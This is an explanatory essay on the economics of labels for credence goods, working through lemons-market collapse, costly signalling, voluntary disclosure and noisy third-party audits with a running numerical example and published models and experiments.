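# Third-party audits, government challenges and honest quality labels for products buyers cannot judge

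## Why a seller's own label tells buyers little

A credence good is a product with a quality that the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Organic vegetables are an example, since eating them does not reveal how the farmer treated the field. The seller usually knows, and usually attaches a label, which here means any public claim that the product has high quality. Buyers who believe the label will pay more, so the seller of a poor product has a reason to use the same label.

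Economists have studied this problem since the early 1970s as part of the theory of asymmetric information, which covers trade where one side knows more than the other. Two remedies are common. In a third-party audit, the seller pays an outside body to check the claim before buyers rely on it. In a government challenge, a public authority disputes the label, tests it and punishes the seller if it proves false. Both remedies cost money and can give wrong results, and people now propose them for the safety claims of AI companies. What they need to achieve depends on what happens in a market without them.

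### Search, experience and credence goods

Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, distinguishes "search qualities", which a buyer can check by inspection before paying, from "experience qualities", which show only in use. The style of a dress is a search quality, and the taste of a brand of canned tuna is an experience quality. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, describe a third category, credence goods. Repair services are a typical example, since a car's owner may never learn whether the part the mechanic replaced was faulty.

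Strictly speaking, the classes sort qualities, not products. A shopper can see the size of a tin of tuna on the shelf and learn its taste at dinner, but cannot tell, even after eating it, whether the crew used a fishing method that spares dolphins.

A false claim about a search quality gains the seller little, because the buyer can detect it before paying. Nelson allows two exceptions. A shop can exaggerate by up to the cost of the trip, since a customer who has already travelled there may buy anyway. And where an advertisement cannot convey some attraction, such as the charm of an apartment, the advertiser may profit from exaggerating a feature that it can specify. Buyers punish false claims about experience qualities mainly by not coming back, so a seller that depends on returning customers loses more by cheating than it gains on the first sale. This works only because buyers learn the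 quality through use. The buyer of a credence good knows no more at the second purchase than at the first, and so returns to a dishonest seller as readily as to an honest one.

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) identifies two senses in which the literature uses "credence good". In the first, buyers do not know what they need and rely on an expert to diagnose and treat the problem. In the second, buyers know what they want, such as organic food or low-emission electricity, but cannot observe whether they received it. A label is a claim about what the buyer receives, so the second sense applies to labels, though most of the evidence comes from the first.

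Some evidence suggests that sellers do take advantage of buyers' ignorance. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study which found that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a physician's relative. Doctors' families may be healthier or warier of surgery than other people, so the gap does not measure fraud, but it is in the direction one would expect if uninformed patients receive more treatment than they need.

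In 2011, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested the effect of repeat purchase more directly, using a laboratory market for expert services with 936 participants. In some versions, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before. This had little effect on how efficiently the market worked, whereas a rule requiring sellers to supply adequate quality had a large effect. Earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, on what they treated as experience goods, had found that reputation helped. Buyers in the 2011 experiment could at least see whether the treatment had worked. People who buy organic vegetables get less feedback than that, so reputation should help them even less.

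### A market in which the label is free

In a small numerical example, many sellers each have one unit to sell. High sellers have a high-quality product and low sellers have a low-quality one. Each seller knows which type it is, but buyers know only the proportion of each type.

| | High seller | Low seller |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all sellers | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Value of the product to a buyer | 100 | 40 |
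| Cost of supplying the product | 80 | 20 |
| Cost of using the label | 0 | 0 |

A seller bears the supply cost only if it sells. Buyers compete, so the price rises to what they expect the product to be worth.

If buyers could see quality, high-quality products would sell for 100 and low-quality products for 40. Every seller would earn 20, and both kinds of trade would be worth having. Suppose instead that buyers cannot see quality and sellers can label their products as they please. If labelled products sold for 100, a low-quality seller would earn 80 with the label and 20 without it, so every low-quality seller would use it. Every product on offer would then carry the label, and since half of them are high-quality, buyers would pay the average, 70. At that price, high-quality sellers would lose 10 on each sale and withdraw. Buyers can foresee this, so they assume that any product still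 on sale is low-quality, whatever its label, and the price falls to 40.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed this result with used cars. Bad cars drive out good ones because both must sell at the same price. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's economics prize, gives a simple condition for collapse. High sellers leave when their own cost or valuation exceeds the buyers' average valuation, here 80 against 70. If two-thirds of sellers were high, the average would be 80 and the market would survive because high sellers would just break even by staying, but buyers would still learn nothing from the label.

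The market can fail more completely when quality varies continuously than when there are only two grades. Akerlof also describes a market in which quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2 and every car is worth 50% more to buyers than to its owner. At any price p, only owners of cars with quality below p offer them for sale, so the average quality on sale is p/2. Buyers value that at 3p/4, which is less than p, so no car sells at any price, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

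Buyers in the running example are not cheated, since they pay 40 for something worth 40. The entire loss comes from trades that do not happen. With 100 sellers, 50 high products that would each have produced a gain of 20 go unsold, so the total gain from trade drops from 2,000 to 1,000. Akerlof made the general point that the cost of dishonesty includes the legitimate business it drives out of existence.

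Used cars behave like credence goods in Akerlof's model because the buyer gets no chance to punish the seller afterwards. They are not actually credence goods, since an owner gradually learns what the car is like. Akerlof lists guarantees, licences and brand names among the institutions that counteract the problem, and says brand names let a disappointed customer retaliate by cutting future purchases. In the example, suppose use reveals quality, and buyers desert a seller entirely once they have caught it in a lie. A low seller that uses the label earns 80 once. Without the label it earns 20 on each sale for as long as its customers return, so honesty is more profitable if it expects more than four sales to each customer. With a credence good, buyers cannot catch the lie, so the seller earns 80 on every sale with the label and 20 without it, and lying is more profitable however many sales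 it makes.

### What counts as a stable outcome

The argument so far has relied on buyers and sellers anticipating one another. The standard way of making this precise is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which imposes two requirements:

1. Each seller does what is best for it given the prices that buyers will pay, and buyers pay what they believe the product to be worth.
2. Buyers' beliefs fit what sellers actually do. If all high sellers and a fifth of low sellers use a label, buyers who see the label work out the odds from those proportions.

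The second requirement does not cover actions that no seller ever takes. Buyers cannot infer anything from the frequency of such an action, and the definition does not specify what they would believe if they saw it. One market can therefore have several equilibria.

In the example, μ is the probability that a labelled product is high, and the price of a labelled product is 40 + 60μ. In a separating equilibrium, only high sellers use the label, so μ is 1 and buyers can believe it. In a pooling equilibrium, high and low sellers act alike, so buyers learn nothing from the label and μ stays at 1/2. High sellers would accept the pooling price of 70 if their costs were 60, but their costs are 80, so only low products trade. In the partly honest equilibrium, which lies between these two, all high sellers and some low sellers use the label, so it informs buyers but is sometimes false.

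High sellers leave if the price falls below 80, so μ must be at least 2/3 to keep them. With equal numbers of high and low sellers, up to half the low sellers can falsely label their products as high quality before the high sellers leave.

A free label cannot separate high-quality sellers from low-quality ones in this market, even partially. If labelled products sold for more than unlabelled ones, both kinds of seller would gain the full price difference by adding the label, so no low-quality seller would hold back. The price difference must therefore be zero.

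Economists call a costless, unverifiable message cheap talk. It can inform when sender and receiver want the same thing. Nelson's example is the claim that Pepto-Bismol is a remedy for upset stomachs. Buyers can believe this because the maker has no wish to attract people with athlete's foot, who would not buy it twice. They have less reason to believe that it is the "most soothing" remedy, because the maker of the least soothing one would like them to believe the same about its own product. Nearly all quality labels make this second kind of claim.

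*Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) studies whether buyers can do better by counting labels, and its answer is discouraging. Buyers who count might notice that something is wrong if, for example, half of all products are high quality but a seller labels 90 per cent of its stock as high quality. In the paper's introductory example, 30 per cent of a dealer's cars are good, and buyers will buy a car if the chance that it is good is at least one half. A dealer who could bind herself to a grading rule would pass all the good cars and three-sevenths of the bad ones. She would then pass 60 per cent of her cars, and buyers would accept them because half would be good.

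If buyers see only the pass rate, the dealer can fail every good car and pass the same number of bad ones instead. The rate stays at 60 per cent, she sells as many cars as before, and she keeps the good cars, which are worth more to her. Buyers who foresee this stop trusting the grade. Lin and Liu show that in a lemons market no useful disclosure is credible when sellers can make such swaps, even if prices adjust. The result requires the seller to be more reluctant to part with high quality than with low. A school that gains more from placing able students than weak ones has no reason to swap them, so its grades can be credible. In the running example, high-quality products cost 80 to supply and low-quality ones 20, so sellers have the same incentive to swap as the car dealer.

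Some sellers will not lie even when it pays. By the arithmetic above, at least half the low sellers must refuse the label out of conscience before high sellers can return. Even that may not be enough. Streb and Torrens (2012), in *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals*, model agents who mean what they say and find that their existence makes trade more likely only if goods are traceable enough to prevent arbitrage. In the example, a less scrupulous trader could buy an honest seller's unlabelled product at 40, put the label on it and sell it for 80.

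### What an informative label must cost

If a free label fails because it is equally attractive to all sellers, the remedy is a label that is less attractive to sellers of low-quality products. Spence (1973) worked this out for education in *Job Market Signaling*. Employers can see whether an applicant has a degree, but not how productive the applicant is. To isolate the effect, Spence assumed that education teaches nothing useful and that productive people need less effort, money or time to get a degree. If employers pay graduates more, only productive applicants find the degree worthwhile, which confirms the employers' expectation that graduates are productive.

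The essential condition is that the label's cost differs enough between high and low sellers. In the running example, this condition is two inequalities. Suppose the label costs a high seller k_H and a low seller k_L, and buyers believe it, so labelled products sell at 100.

- A high seller that uses the label earns 100 − 80 − k_H. Its alternative is to stay out and earn nothing, so k_H can be at most 20.
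- A low seller that uses the label earns 100 − 20 − k_L. Its alternative is to sell without the label at 40 and earn 20, so k_L must be at least 60.

Honest labelling therefore needs a label that costs low sellers at least three times what it costs high sellers. The cost can be a possible loss, since a seller that is indifferent to risk treats a 60 per cent chance of losing 100 as a cost of 60. A chance of failing an audit or paying a fine can serve as the cost in the same way, provided that low sellers face the greater chance.

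Spending heavily does not by itself make a seller's claim of quality credible. Nelson argued that heavy advertising can be informative even when the advertisements have no content, because a good brand recovers the expense through repeat purchases and a bad brand does not. This requires buyers to learn the product's quality after they buy it. If they never do, a campaign costs both kinds of seller the same and brings both the same return. It would have to cost 60 per unit to deter low-quality sellers, but high-quality sellers cannot afford more than 20.

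Labels with intermediate costs produce partial honesty. Suppose the label costs a high seller nothing and a low seller 50. If no low seller used it, labelled products would sell for 100, and a low seller would earn 30 by using the label and 20 without it. Some low sellers therefore use it, which lowers the price of labelled products until it reaches 90, where a low seller earns 20 either way. At that price, one low seller in five uses the label, five labelled products in six are high, and high sellers still earn 10. If the label cost low sellers less than 40, all of them would prefer to use it at any price that kept high sellers in the market.

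In Spence's theory, a label can be wasteful or go unused. If it costs high sellers the full 20, buyers can trust it completely, but high sellers spend their entire gain from trade on it, and the total gain is the same 1,000 as in the collapsed market. Buyers' beliefs about a label can also be self-fulfilling in either direction. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that Spence's model also has an equilibrium in which employers ignore education and nobody acquires any. Similarly, if buyers regard a label that costs high sellers 10 and low sellers 70 as meaningless, no seller pays for it, so buyers see nothing that would correct their belief.

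Later theorists, including Cho and Kreps (1987), argued that such beliefs are often unreasonable. A low-quality seller would be worse off buying this label even if everyone believed it, so a buyer who sees it should infer that the seller is high-quality. The argument is persuasive for buyers who know what the label costs both kinds of seller, but shoppers looking at unfamiliar certification marks rarely know this.

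### When sellers can prove what they claim

An older hope is that markets will bring out the truth without penalties or costly signals. Grossman makes this argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and economists usually credit it jointly to Grossman and Paul Milgrom. It assumes that sellers can prove their quality at no cost if they choose to.

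Suppose there are four grades in equal numbers, worth 100, 80, 60 and 40 to buyers. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay the average of 70, so sellers of the top two grades would do better by proving their quality. Buyers would then pay only 50 for an unproven product, the average of the remaining two grades, so sellers of the 60 grade would prefer to prove theirs too. Only sellers of the worst grade would stay silent, and buyers could infer the grade from their silence. This is the reverse of the collapse that Akerlof described. Long (2023) derives the same outcome for continuously varying quality in *The Market for Lemons and the Regulator's Signalling Problem*, where every seller except the very worst discloses if certificates are free and truthful.

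The conclusion needs several premises:

1. A seller can stay silent but cannot make a false claim, because buyers can check the proof.
2. Proof costs nothing.
3. Buyers know that the seller has the information and could prove it.
4. Buyers notice silence and draw the unflattering conclusion.

The first premise fails for credence goods. A high seller in the running example would like to prove its quality and sell at 100, but it can show buyers nothing that a low seller could not also show. Buyers then cannot infer low quality from silence, since a seller without a proof may have had no means of giving one. A warranty does not solve the problem. It works for washing machines because buyers can see a breakdown, so a promise to pay for repairs costs the maker of a bad machine more than the maker of a good one, which is Spence's condition again. But a promise to compensate customers if their vegetables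 were not organic costs a dishonest grower nothing, because customers will never have grounds to claim.

Someone can provide the missing proof by inspecting the farm. That satisfies the first premise but violates the second, because inspection costs money. Long shows that even a modest fee deters some sellers when certificates are perfectly accurate. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the fee is c, only sellers with quality of at least 2c buy a certificate. A certifier that sets the fee to maximise its own profit charges 1/4, which leaves the lower half of the market uncertified.

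### Quality that sellers have and quality that sellers choose

So far, each seller's quality has been fixed, like whether the farm's soil is clean. Honest labelling then means that high-quality sellers use the label and low-quality sellers don't, so buyers can tell them apart. Often, though, the seller chooses its quality, perhaps after attaching the label. The label is then a promise, and honest labelling means delivering the promised quality.

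Suppose each seller in the running example can supply either quality, at a cost of 80 for high or 20 for low. If buyers trust the label and pay 100, a seller saves 60 by delivering low quality, and every seller does so if nothing stops them. Buyers again pay 40. The collapse looks the same from outside, but the market now has no high-quality sellers waiting to return, because the sellers who could have supplied high quality are the same ones supplying low quality.

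*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) gives the classic answer for experience goods. According to Rasmusen's summary in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (1989), sellers keep quality high to protect future profits, which requires that the expected future price exceed marginal cost. Buyers pay a premium that a seller loses if caught cheating, so this remedy also fails when buyers never discover the cheating.

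Competition can help if buyers see some sign of quality. In *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers*, Wolitzky (2026) studies sellers that choose their quality at a fixed price while buyers see only a noisy signal of it. A lone seller would cut quality if every buyer were sure to buy, so buyers must sometimes refuse. With more sellers, one that cuts quality is less likely to look like the best on offer, so buyers can be less suspicious. But if the signal is too noisy, no trade takes place, no matter how many sellers there are. A pure credence good is the extreme case, because its buyers see nothing that indicates quality.

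How much a check can cost also depends on whether sellers choose their quality. When quality is given, a high-quality seller's alternative to labelling is to leave the market, so it will pay up to 20 to stay. A seller that chooses its quality can instead supply a low-quality product and sell it unlabelled at 40, earning 20. It would earn the same from a labelled high-quality product if proof were free, so any positive cost of proof makes low quality more profitable. The exact tie is specific to these numbers (if buyers valued high quality at 110, the seller would pay up to 10 for proof), but in general sellers will pay less for proof when they can choose their quality. A costly check can therefore make every label true and still leave buyers with fewer good products, because sellers earn more from unlabelled low quality than from supplying and proving high quality. The running example treats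 quality as given unless the text says otherwise.

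## Voluntary audits that cost money and make mistakes

A high seller that cannot prove its own quality may be able to pay someone else to check it. Suppose an auditor will examine any seller that applies. A seller that passes may use a quality label, and one that fails can still sell its product without the label. Buyers see the label and know how reliable the audit is, but they do not see who applied and failed. The seller pays an audit fee, F, whatever the result. F includes everything the audit costs the seller, including staff time and access.

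The auditor passes a low-quality product with probability β, the false pass rate, and fails a high-quality product with probability α, the false failure rate. These mistakes are honest, and nobody can forge the label. Whether an auditor paid by sellers stays honest is a separate problem.

### The fee that keeps low sellers away

Assume first that the auditor never fails a high-quality product, so α is 0. If buyers trust the label, labelled products sell for 100, and each seller compares the fee with what it expects to gain.

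- A high seller passes for certain. As with any other cost of labelling, it will pay at most 20.
- A low seller would gain 60 from the label but passes only with probability β, so it stays away if F is at least 60β.

Honest labelling is therefore stable when

60β ≤ F ≤ 20.

If the auditor passes one in ten low-quality products (β = 0.1), the fee must be between 6 and 20. At β = 0.3, it must be between 18 and 20. Above β = 1/3, no fee works, because any fee that deters low-quality sellers is more than high-quality sellers can afford.

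It may seem odd that an audit can be too cheap. But an imperfect audit is a lottery ticket for a low seller. If it fails, it sells at 40, as it would have done anyway, so a free ticket is always worth taking. Publishing the names of sellers that failed would not change this, since buyers already assume that an unlabelled product is low-quality. Only an audit that never passes a low product can be free and still keep every low seller away. (A fine for false labels could do some of the fee's work.)

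This is another form of Spence's condition. Both kinds of seller pay the same fee per audit, but at β = 0.1 a low seller needs ten audits on average to get one label. With a fee of 6, a label costs a high seller 6 and a low seller an average of 60.

False failures lower the other limit, the most a high seller will pay for the audit. A high seller now earns its 20 only with probability 1 − α and has to leave the market if it fails, so it will pay at most 20(1 − α), which is 16 at α = 0.2. A workable fee then exists only if 1 − α is at least 3β, which means the audit must pass high sellers at least three times as often as low ones. An audit that fails half of all good products can still support honest labels if it passes no more than one bad product in six.

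In this market, false passes do more damage than false failures because a false label is worth 60 to a low-quality seller and a true one is worth only 20 to a high-quality seller. Each additional percentage point of false passes therefore raises the lower limit by 0.6, while each additional point of false failures reduces the upper limit by 0.2. If high quality were cheap to supply, the two errors would be closer in importance.

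### Trade without full honesty

A fee below the lower limit does not necessarily ruin the market. With β = 0.1, α = 0 and a fee of 3, every low seller applies and one in ten passes. Among 100 sellers, 50 high products and 5 low ones carry the label, so a labelled product is high-quality with probability 10/11. Buyers allow for the errors and pay about 94.5, which leaves high sellers about 11.5 after the fee. Low sellers expect to gain about 5.5 from applying, more than the fee of 3, so they keep applying.

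As the fee rises past 5.45, some low sellers stop applying and the labelled price increases, until none of them apply at a fee of 6. The table shows the total gain from trade among 100 sellers if the whole fee is a real cost, such as inspectors' time, rather than profit for the auditor.

| Fee (β = 0.1, α = 0) | Who applies | Price of a labelled product | Total gain from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
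| 1 | All sellers | 94.5 | 1,900 |
| 3 | All sellers | 94.5 | 1,700 |
| 5 | All sellers | 94.5 | 1,500 |
| 6 | High sellers only | 100 | 1,700 |
| 10 | High sellers only | 100 | 1,500 |
| 20 | High sellers only | 100 | 1,000 |

With no audit, the total is 1,000. The most valuable audit in this table is the cheapest, even though its label is sometimes false, while an honest label at a fee of 20 adds nothing to the total. This ranking treats a falsely labelled product as no worse than the same product without a label. It would be wrong where relying on a false label could hurt people, such as those with a nut allergy.

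Subsidising an audit is different from making it cheaper to carry out. Suppose an audit costs 6 and the government pays half. Each seller then pays 3, all 100 apply, and the audits cost 600 in total instead of 300. The total gain falls from 1,700 to 1,400, and the label becomes less reliable.

Grover and Bansal reach a similar conclusion about subsidies for environmental labels in *Imperfect Certification under Cournot Duopoly*. In their model, one "green" and one "brown" firm choose how much to produce, and a noisy test decides whether a firm that applies gets a label. In their worked case, the green firm passes half the time and the brown firm a fifth of the time. Only the green firm applies if the fee is between 2.11 and about 9.8, the upper limit given by their formula, and both apply if it is below 1.34. A subsidy that cut the fee from 2.5 to 1 would therefore bring the brown firm in.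 Between 1.34 and 2.11, neither pattern is stable. The running example has a similar range, between 5.45 and 6, in which some but not all low sellers apply.

Some trade can survive even when no fee would make the label honest. At β = 0.4, a free audit gives labels to 50 high-quality and 20 low-quality products. These sell for about 82.9, slightly more than the 80 that high-quality sellers need to stay in the market. A free audit can keep those sellers in the market up to β = 1/2, where two-thirds of labelled products are high-quality and the price is exactly 80.

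### Trying again after a failure

Sellers that fail an audit may be able to reapply without buyers finding out. If the errors in each audit are independent, this does not change the limits for honest labelling. A seller that has failed cannot recover its fee and has the same chance of passing as before, so another attempt is worth the fee if and only if the first one was.

Retests have some benefit within the limits. At α = 0.2 and a fee of 10, a high seller needs 1.25 audits on average, at a total cost of 12.5, and always gets the label eventually. Without retests, a fifth of high sellers would drop out through bad luck. Across 50 high sellers, the expected gain after fees is 375 with retests and 300 without.

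Below the lower limit, retests are much more harmful. At β = 0.1 and a fee of 3, a low seller that keeps applying expects to spend 30 on a label that adds about 54.5 to its price. If buyers kept paying a premium close to that, every low seller would keep applying until it was certified. Every product would then carry the label, as if it were free, and high sellers would leave. A fee of 3 therefore supports a partly honest market only if each seller has one attempt.

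A fee only a little below the limit is less dangerous. At a fee of 5, low sellers stop gaining from further attempts once one in five of them has a label and the labelled price has fallen to 90. High sellers still earn 5 at that price. By the same arithmetic, trade continues despite hidden retests at β = 0.1 as long as the fee is above about 4.4.

Whether retests help or harm depends on which mistakes the auditor makes. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim (2019), in *Welfare Effects of Certification under Latent Adverse Selection*, study a test that sometimes fails good products but never passes bad ones. They assume sellers cannot repeat the test. If sellers could retest for free, every seller of a good product could keep trying until it passed, and buyers would end up fully informed.

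Independence of errors is a strong assumption, because an auditor that uses the same method each time will often overlook the same defect again. If the result would always be the same, a second attempt is pointless and hidden retests do no harm. But a seller may then know in advance that the audit will miss its defect. Mahenc and Volle (2021), in *Price Signaling and Quality Monitoring in Markets for Credence Goods*, recall that Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software designed to cheat on emissions tests. The cars met American limits during the test but emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxides on the road.

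For a seller like that, the chance of a false pass is close to 1, whatever the average for all low sellers. Suppose a tenth of low sellers know that the audit will miss their defect, and the rest know that it won't. The average β is still 0.1, but a fee of 6 no longer produces an honest label. The informed tenth would pay up to about 54.5, far more than any high seller, so a fee that kept them out would also keep out every high seller. One label in eleven is false at every fee up to about 14.5, the point at which high sellers drop out. Published error rates are therefore a poor guide to the right fee if sellers can predict their own results.

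### Choosing among auditors

Sellers may also have several auditors to choose from. Suppose two auditors each charge 10 and award the same label. Both pass all good products, but the strict auditor passes 5 per cent of low products and the lenient one 30 per cent. Before the fee, a low seller expects to gain 3 from applying to the strict auditor and 18 from applying to the lenient one. If only the strict auditor were available, low sellers would not apply, because the fee exceeds their expected gain, and the label would be honest. When the lenient auditor is also available, so many low sellers apply to it that high sellers cannot recover the fee, so they leave.

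The condition for honest labelling must hold at every auditor that can award the label. If they all charge the same, only the most lenient auditor's β matters. A high average standard among auditors does not guarantee honest labelling, even if most sellers choose a strict one.

This depends on buyers not knowing which auditor a seller used. If each auditor had its own recognisable mark, high sellers would go to the strict auditor, and buyers would pay 100 for a product with its mark. Buyers would pay 40 for a product with the lenient auditor's mark, so low sellers would have no reason to buy that mark.

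*Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (Banerjee, Kempe and Kleinberg, 2021) shows that firms behave differently when buyers can see which test they chose. Two firms each commit to a pass mark before learning the quality of their own product, and a buyer who sees both pass marks and both results picks one product. The firms spread their choices evenly on both sides of the median difficulty rather than favouring easy tests, because passing an easy test does little to win the buyer if the rival has passed a hard one. The buyer picks the worse product about 23 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent if both firms take the median test. A buyer who could assign the tests would do best to give one firm a hard test and the other an easy one, which would cut the error rate to about 17 per cent.

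Banerjee and his co-authors find that banning the hardest fifth of tests slightly improves the buyer's choice. In the running example, the natural remedy would be to ban lenient tests instead. The remedies differ because of what firms know as well as what buyers see. A low-quality seller in the running example knows its quality is low and wants the test it is most likely to pass, while the firms in *Threshold Tests* do not yet know their own quality.

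### Why models of noisy certification disagree

Economic models of noisy certification appear to conflict. Some have a separating equilibrium, in which only good firms apply for a label, while others have none. Grover and Bansal report that Liang and Jensen (2007) describe a pooling equilibrium, and that Mason (2011) finds separation is possible if the test is expensive enough and pooling occurs if it is cheap.

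The difference seems to lie in how a bad product gets its label. Liang and Jensen consider firms that mislabel their goods even though the certifier is accurate. An audit fee cannot deter a firm that attaches a label it has not earned, so they propose a high rate of monitoring and a penalty for those caught. In Mason's model, a firm has to take the test to get the label, and green firms are more likely to pass. The fee can then deter other firms from taking the test, as it does in the running example.

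In Mason's separating equilibrium, however, both green and brown firms earn lower profits than they would with no information, and the effect on welfare is ambiguous. High sellers in the running example, by contrast, can only gain from an audit, because without one they sell nothing.

Grover and Bansal also find an apparent exception to the rule that a free, imperfect audit attracts every low seller. When the green firm is almost certain to pass, the brown firm stays away even if the audit is free. With only two firms, the brown firm profits from being clearly different from its rival, and it would lose that advantage if both had labels. The effect is real, but the model exaggerates it. Its profit formulas count only cases where exactly one firm gets the label, so a brown firm that passes alongside a green one earns no revenue. In a market with many sellers, one low seller's label has no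 noticeable effect on how buyers see the others, so a low seller again gains from taking a free audit.

#### Prices as a second signal

Sellers in the running example take the price as given. A firm with some market power might use a high price to show that its product is good. Mahenc and Volle find that this fails for credence goods without an audit, and that even an inaccurate audit can make it work.

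To illustrate with numbers that fit the model's formulas, suppose a green product costs 10 to make, a brown one costs nothing, and buyers value green quality at between 0 and 30. If buyers could see quality, green firms would charge 20. When they cannot, a brown firm will copy any price at which it can sell something. Only a price of 30 would stop it, and at that price the green firm would have no customers either.

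If a public audit identifies a firm's type with probability 0.2, buyers discount the cheat's product by a fifth, and none will pay more than 24 for it. A green firm that charges 24 leaves the cheat with no sales and still sells to the fifth of buyers who value its own product at more than 24. If the audit identifies a firm's type with probability of at least one third, the green firm can charge the ordinary price of 20 and still leave the cheat with no sales.

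Even such a poor audit is useful here because the price, not the audit fee, deters cheats. Green firms lose sales because the audit is inaccurate. They must also find the high price worth charging, and Mahenc and Volle show that they do so only at some levels of accuracy. A good audit partly identifies a green firm whatever price it sets, which can tempt the firm to abandon the high price.

#### Audits that make the market worse

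In the running example, an audit never leads to a worse outcome than the collapsed market it replaces. Creane and colleagues start from a market that has not collapsed, where good and bad products sell together at an average price that good sellers can accept. Certification then separates some of the good products from the rest. The average quality of the uncertified products falls, and if it falls far enough, good sellers without a certificate have to stop selling.

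The same thing happens in the running example if high quality costs 60 to supply instead of 80. With no audit, everyone sells at 70 and the total gain from trade is 3,000. If a free audit passes no low-quality products but fails 40 per cent of high-quality ones, every high-quality seller applies, since a pass raises its price to 100, and 30 of the 50 pass. The other 20 are left among 50 low-quality sellers. Buyers will pay only about 57 for an unlabelled product, so those 20 withdraw and the total gain falls by more than a quarter, to 2,200.

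An audit that makes more mistakes can do less harm. If it failed 60 per cent of high-quality products, 30 high-quality sellers would remain in the unlabelled pool, the price there would be 62.5, and all 30 would keep selling.

In Creane and colleagues' model, buyers differ in how much they value quality, so certification also has the benefit of directing good products to the people who want them most. Cheap and accurate certification raises welfare, while very expensive or very inaccurate certification may attract no applicants and change nothing. Certification does harm between these extremes. If half of all sellers are high-quality and production costs at least a quarter of what the keenest buyer would pay, the uncertified market collapses when even a small share of good sellers leave it for the certified one. Creane and colleagues contrast this with Mason and Sterbenz (1994) and Mason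 (2011), in which certification worsens the market because low-quality sellers imitate high-quality ones. They also cite Bonroy and Constantatos (2008) among studies in which labels reduce welfare in other ways.

Whether to introduce an audit depends first on whether good sellers are already trading. A poor audit may bring some of them back if they have left, but it may push some out if they are still in the market.

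#### Too much monitoring

Liebi (2002), in *Monitoring Eco-Labels*, argues that competition can produce too much checking. His firms choose their quality in every period, and buyers abandon a firm for good once someone exposes a false label. As in Klein and Leffler's account of experience goods, the prospect of future profit keeps firms honest. In Liebi's model the chance of exposure must be at least

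m = c(1 − δ)/(p − δc),

where c is the extra cost of high quality, p is the price of a labelled product, and δ is the value of a unit of profit next period relative to one now. With c = 60 and δ = 0.9, a price of 66 requires a 50 per cent chance of exposure, whereas a price of 80 requires only 23 per cent. A higher profit margin is a substitute for monitoring.

With free entry, new firms undercut any price that leaves a profit, and the lower price requires more monitoring to keep firms honest. This continues until monitoring costs use up the entire profit margin. Society would be better off with a somewhat higher price and fewer inspections, even though some buyers would be priced out. Liebi adds that imperfect competition might be desirable in such a market.

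Liebi's conclusion depends on repeated sales, quality that firms choose, and monitoring costs that rise with the chance of exposure. None of these is present in the running example, where quality is given and each seller sells once. Something similar can happen there, because any part of the fee above 60β is wasted if the fee is a real cost, but nothing in the model pushes the fee up. Liebi's argument also requires buyers to hear about the cheats that monitoring exposes.

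### A laboratory market with two sellers

Shapiro and Vu (2025), in *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers*, ask whether sellers might prefer noisy audits, though most of this theory assumes that noise hurts good sellers. If two sellers have equally good products and accurate certificates, buyers see them as identical, and the sellers compete on price until neither makes a profit. If one of them fails the audit by mistake, the other can charge a premium. But noise also makes certificates less informative, which reduces the premium buyers will pay.

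For buyers who care only about the average outcome, the loss of information outweighs the other effect, so accurate certificates are more profitable. Noisy certificates can be more profitable if buyers are loss-averse, meaning they mind a disappointing product more than they enjoy a pleasant surprise. When certificates are noisy, a product without one might be good or bad, and loss-averse buyers mark it down for that risk as well as for its lower average quality. This widens the gap between products with and without certificates.

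Shapiro and Vu tested the idea with 152 students in Vietnam between 2021 and 2023. In each round the software formed new groups of two sellers and two buyers. Each seller had two units to sell and no production costs, and each buyer could buy one unit. The software drew each seller's quality from between 50 and 100, or between 80 and 100 in the narrow-range sessions. Each market had three versions, with no certification, accurate certification or noisy certification. A certificate cost 10, 15, 20 or 25. A noisy certificate was accurate with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9, which everyone knew, and otherwise showed a random quality from the range. After seeing the result, a seller could reveal it or make an unverified claim instead. Sellers then set prices and buyers chose.

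The averages per person and round were as follows, with sellers' profits after certification fees.

| Quality range and certification | Share of sellers certifying | Price asked | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–100, none | – | 70.9 | 48.8 | 9.5 |
| 50–100, accurate | 55% | 63.6 | 42.6 | 16.8 |
| 50–100, noisy | 45% | 75.3 | 44.8 | 4.5 |
| 80–100, none | – | 55.7 | 49.2 | 39.3 |
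| 80–100, accurate | 56% | 60.3 | 45.8 | 36.2 |
| 80–100, noisy | 27% | 78.7 | 64.1 | 15.3 |

Sellers earned more with noisy certificates than with accurate ones in both markets, but the difference was statistically significant only in the narrow-range market, where it was about 40 per cent. Buyers did much worse with noisy certificates in both markets. After fees, neither kind of certification significantly raised the combined profits of buyers and sellers, and noisy certification reduced them.

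The finding about buyers looks more secure than the explanation for sellers' profits. In the narrow-range market with noisy certificates, three-quarters of sellers displayed no certificate, yet prices were 23 points higher than in the market where certificates did not exist. Noisy certificates seem a weak explanation for so large a gap. Each narrow-range version ran in a single session of 12 or 20 participants, so one group's pricing habits could account for some of it. The significance tests also appear to count every seller in every round as a separate observation, which would make the results look more certain than they are. Shapiro and Vu suggest that buyers' differing interpretations of a noisy certificate may have weakened competition, apart from any loss aversion.

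The experiment also does not test the main danger of a false or missing label, which is that good sellers leave the market. High quality cost nothing extra to produce, so good sellers never had a reason to leave. Participants learned the true quality after each round, so the product was not strictly a credence good.

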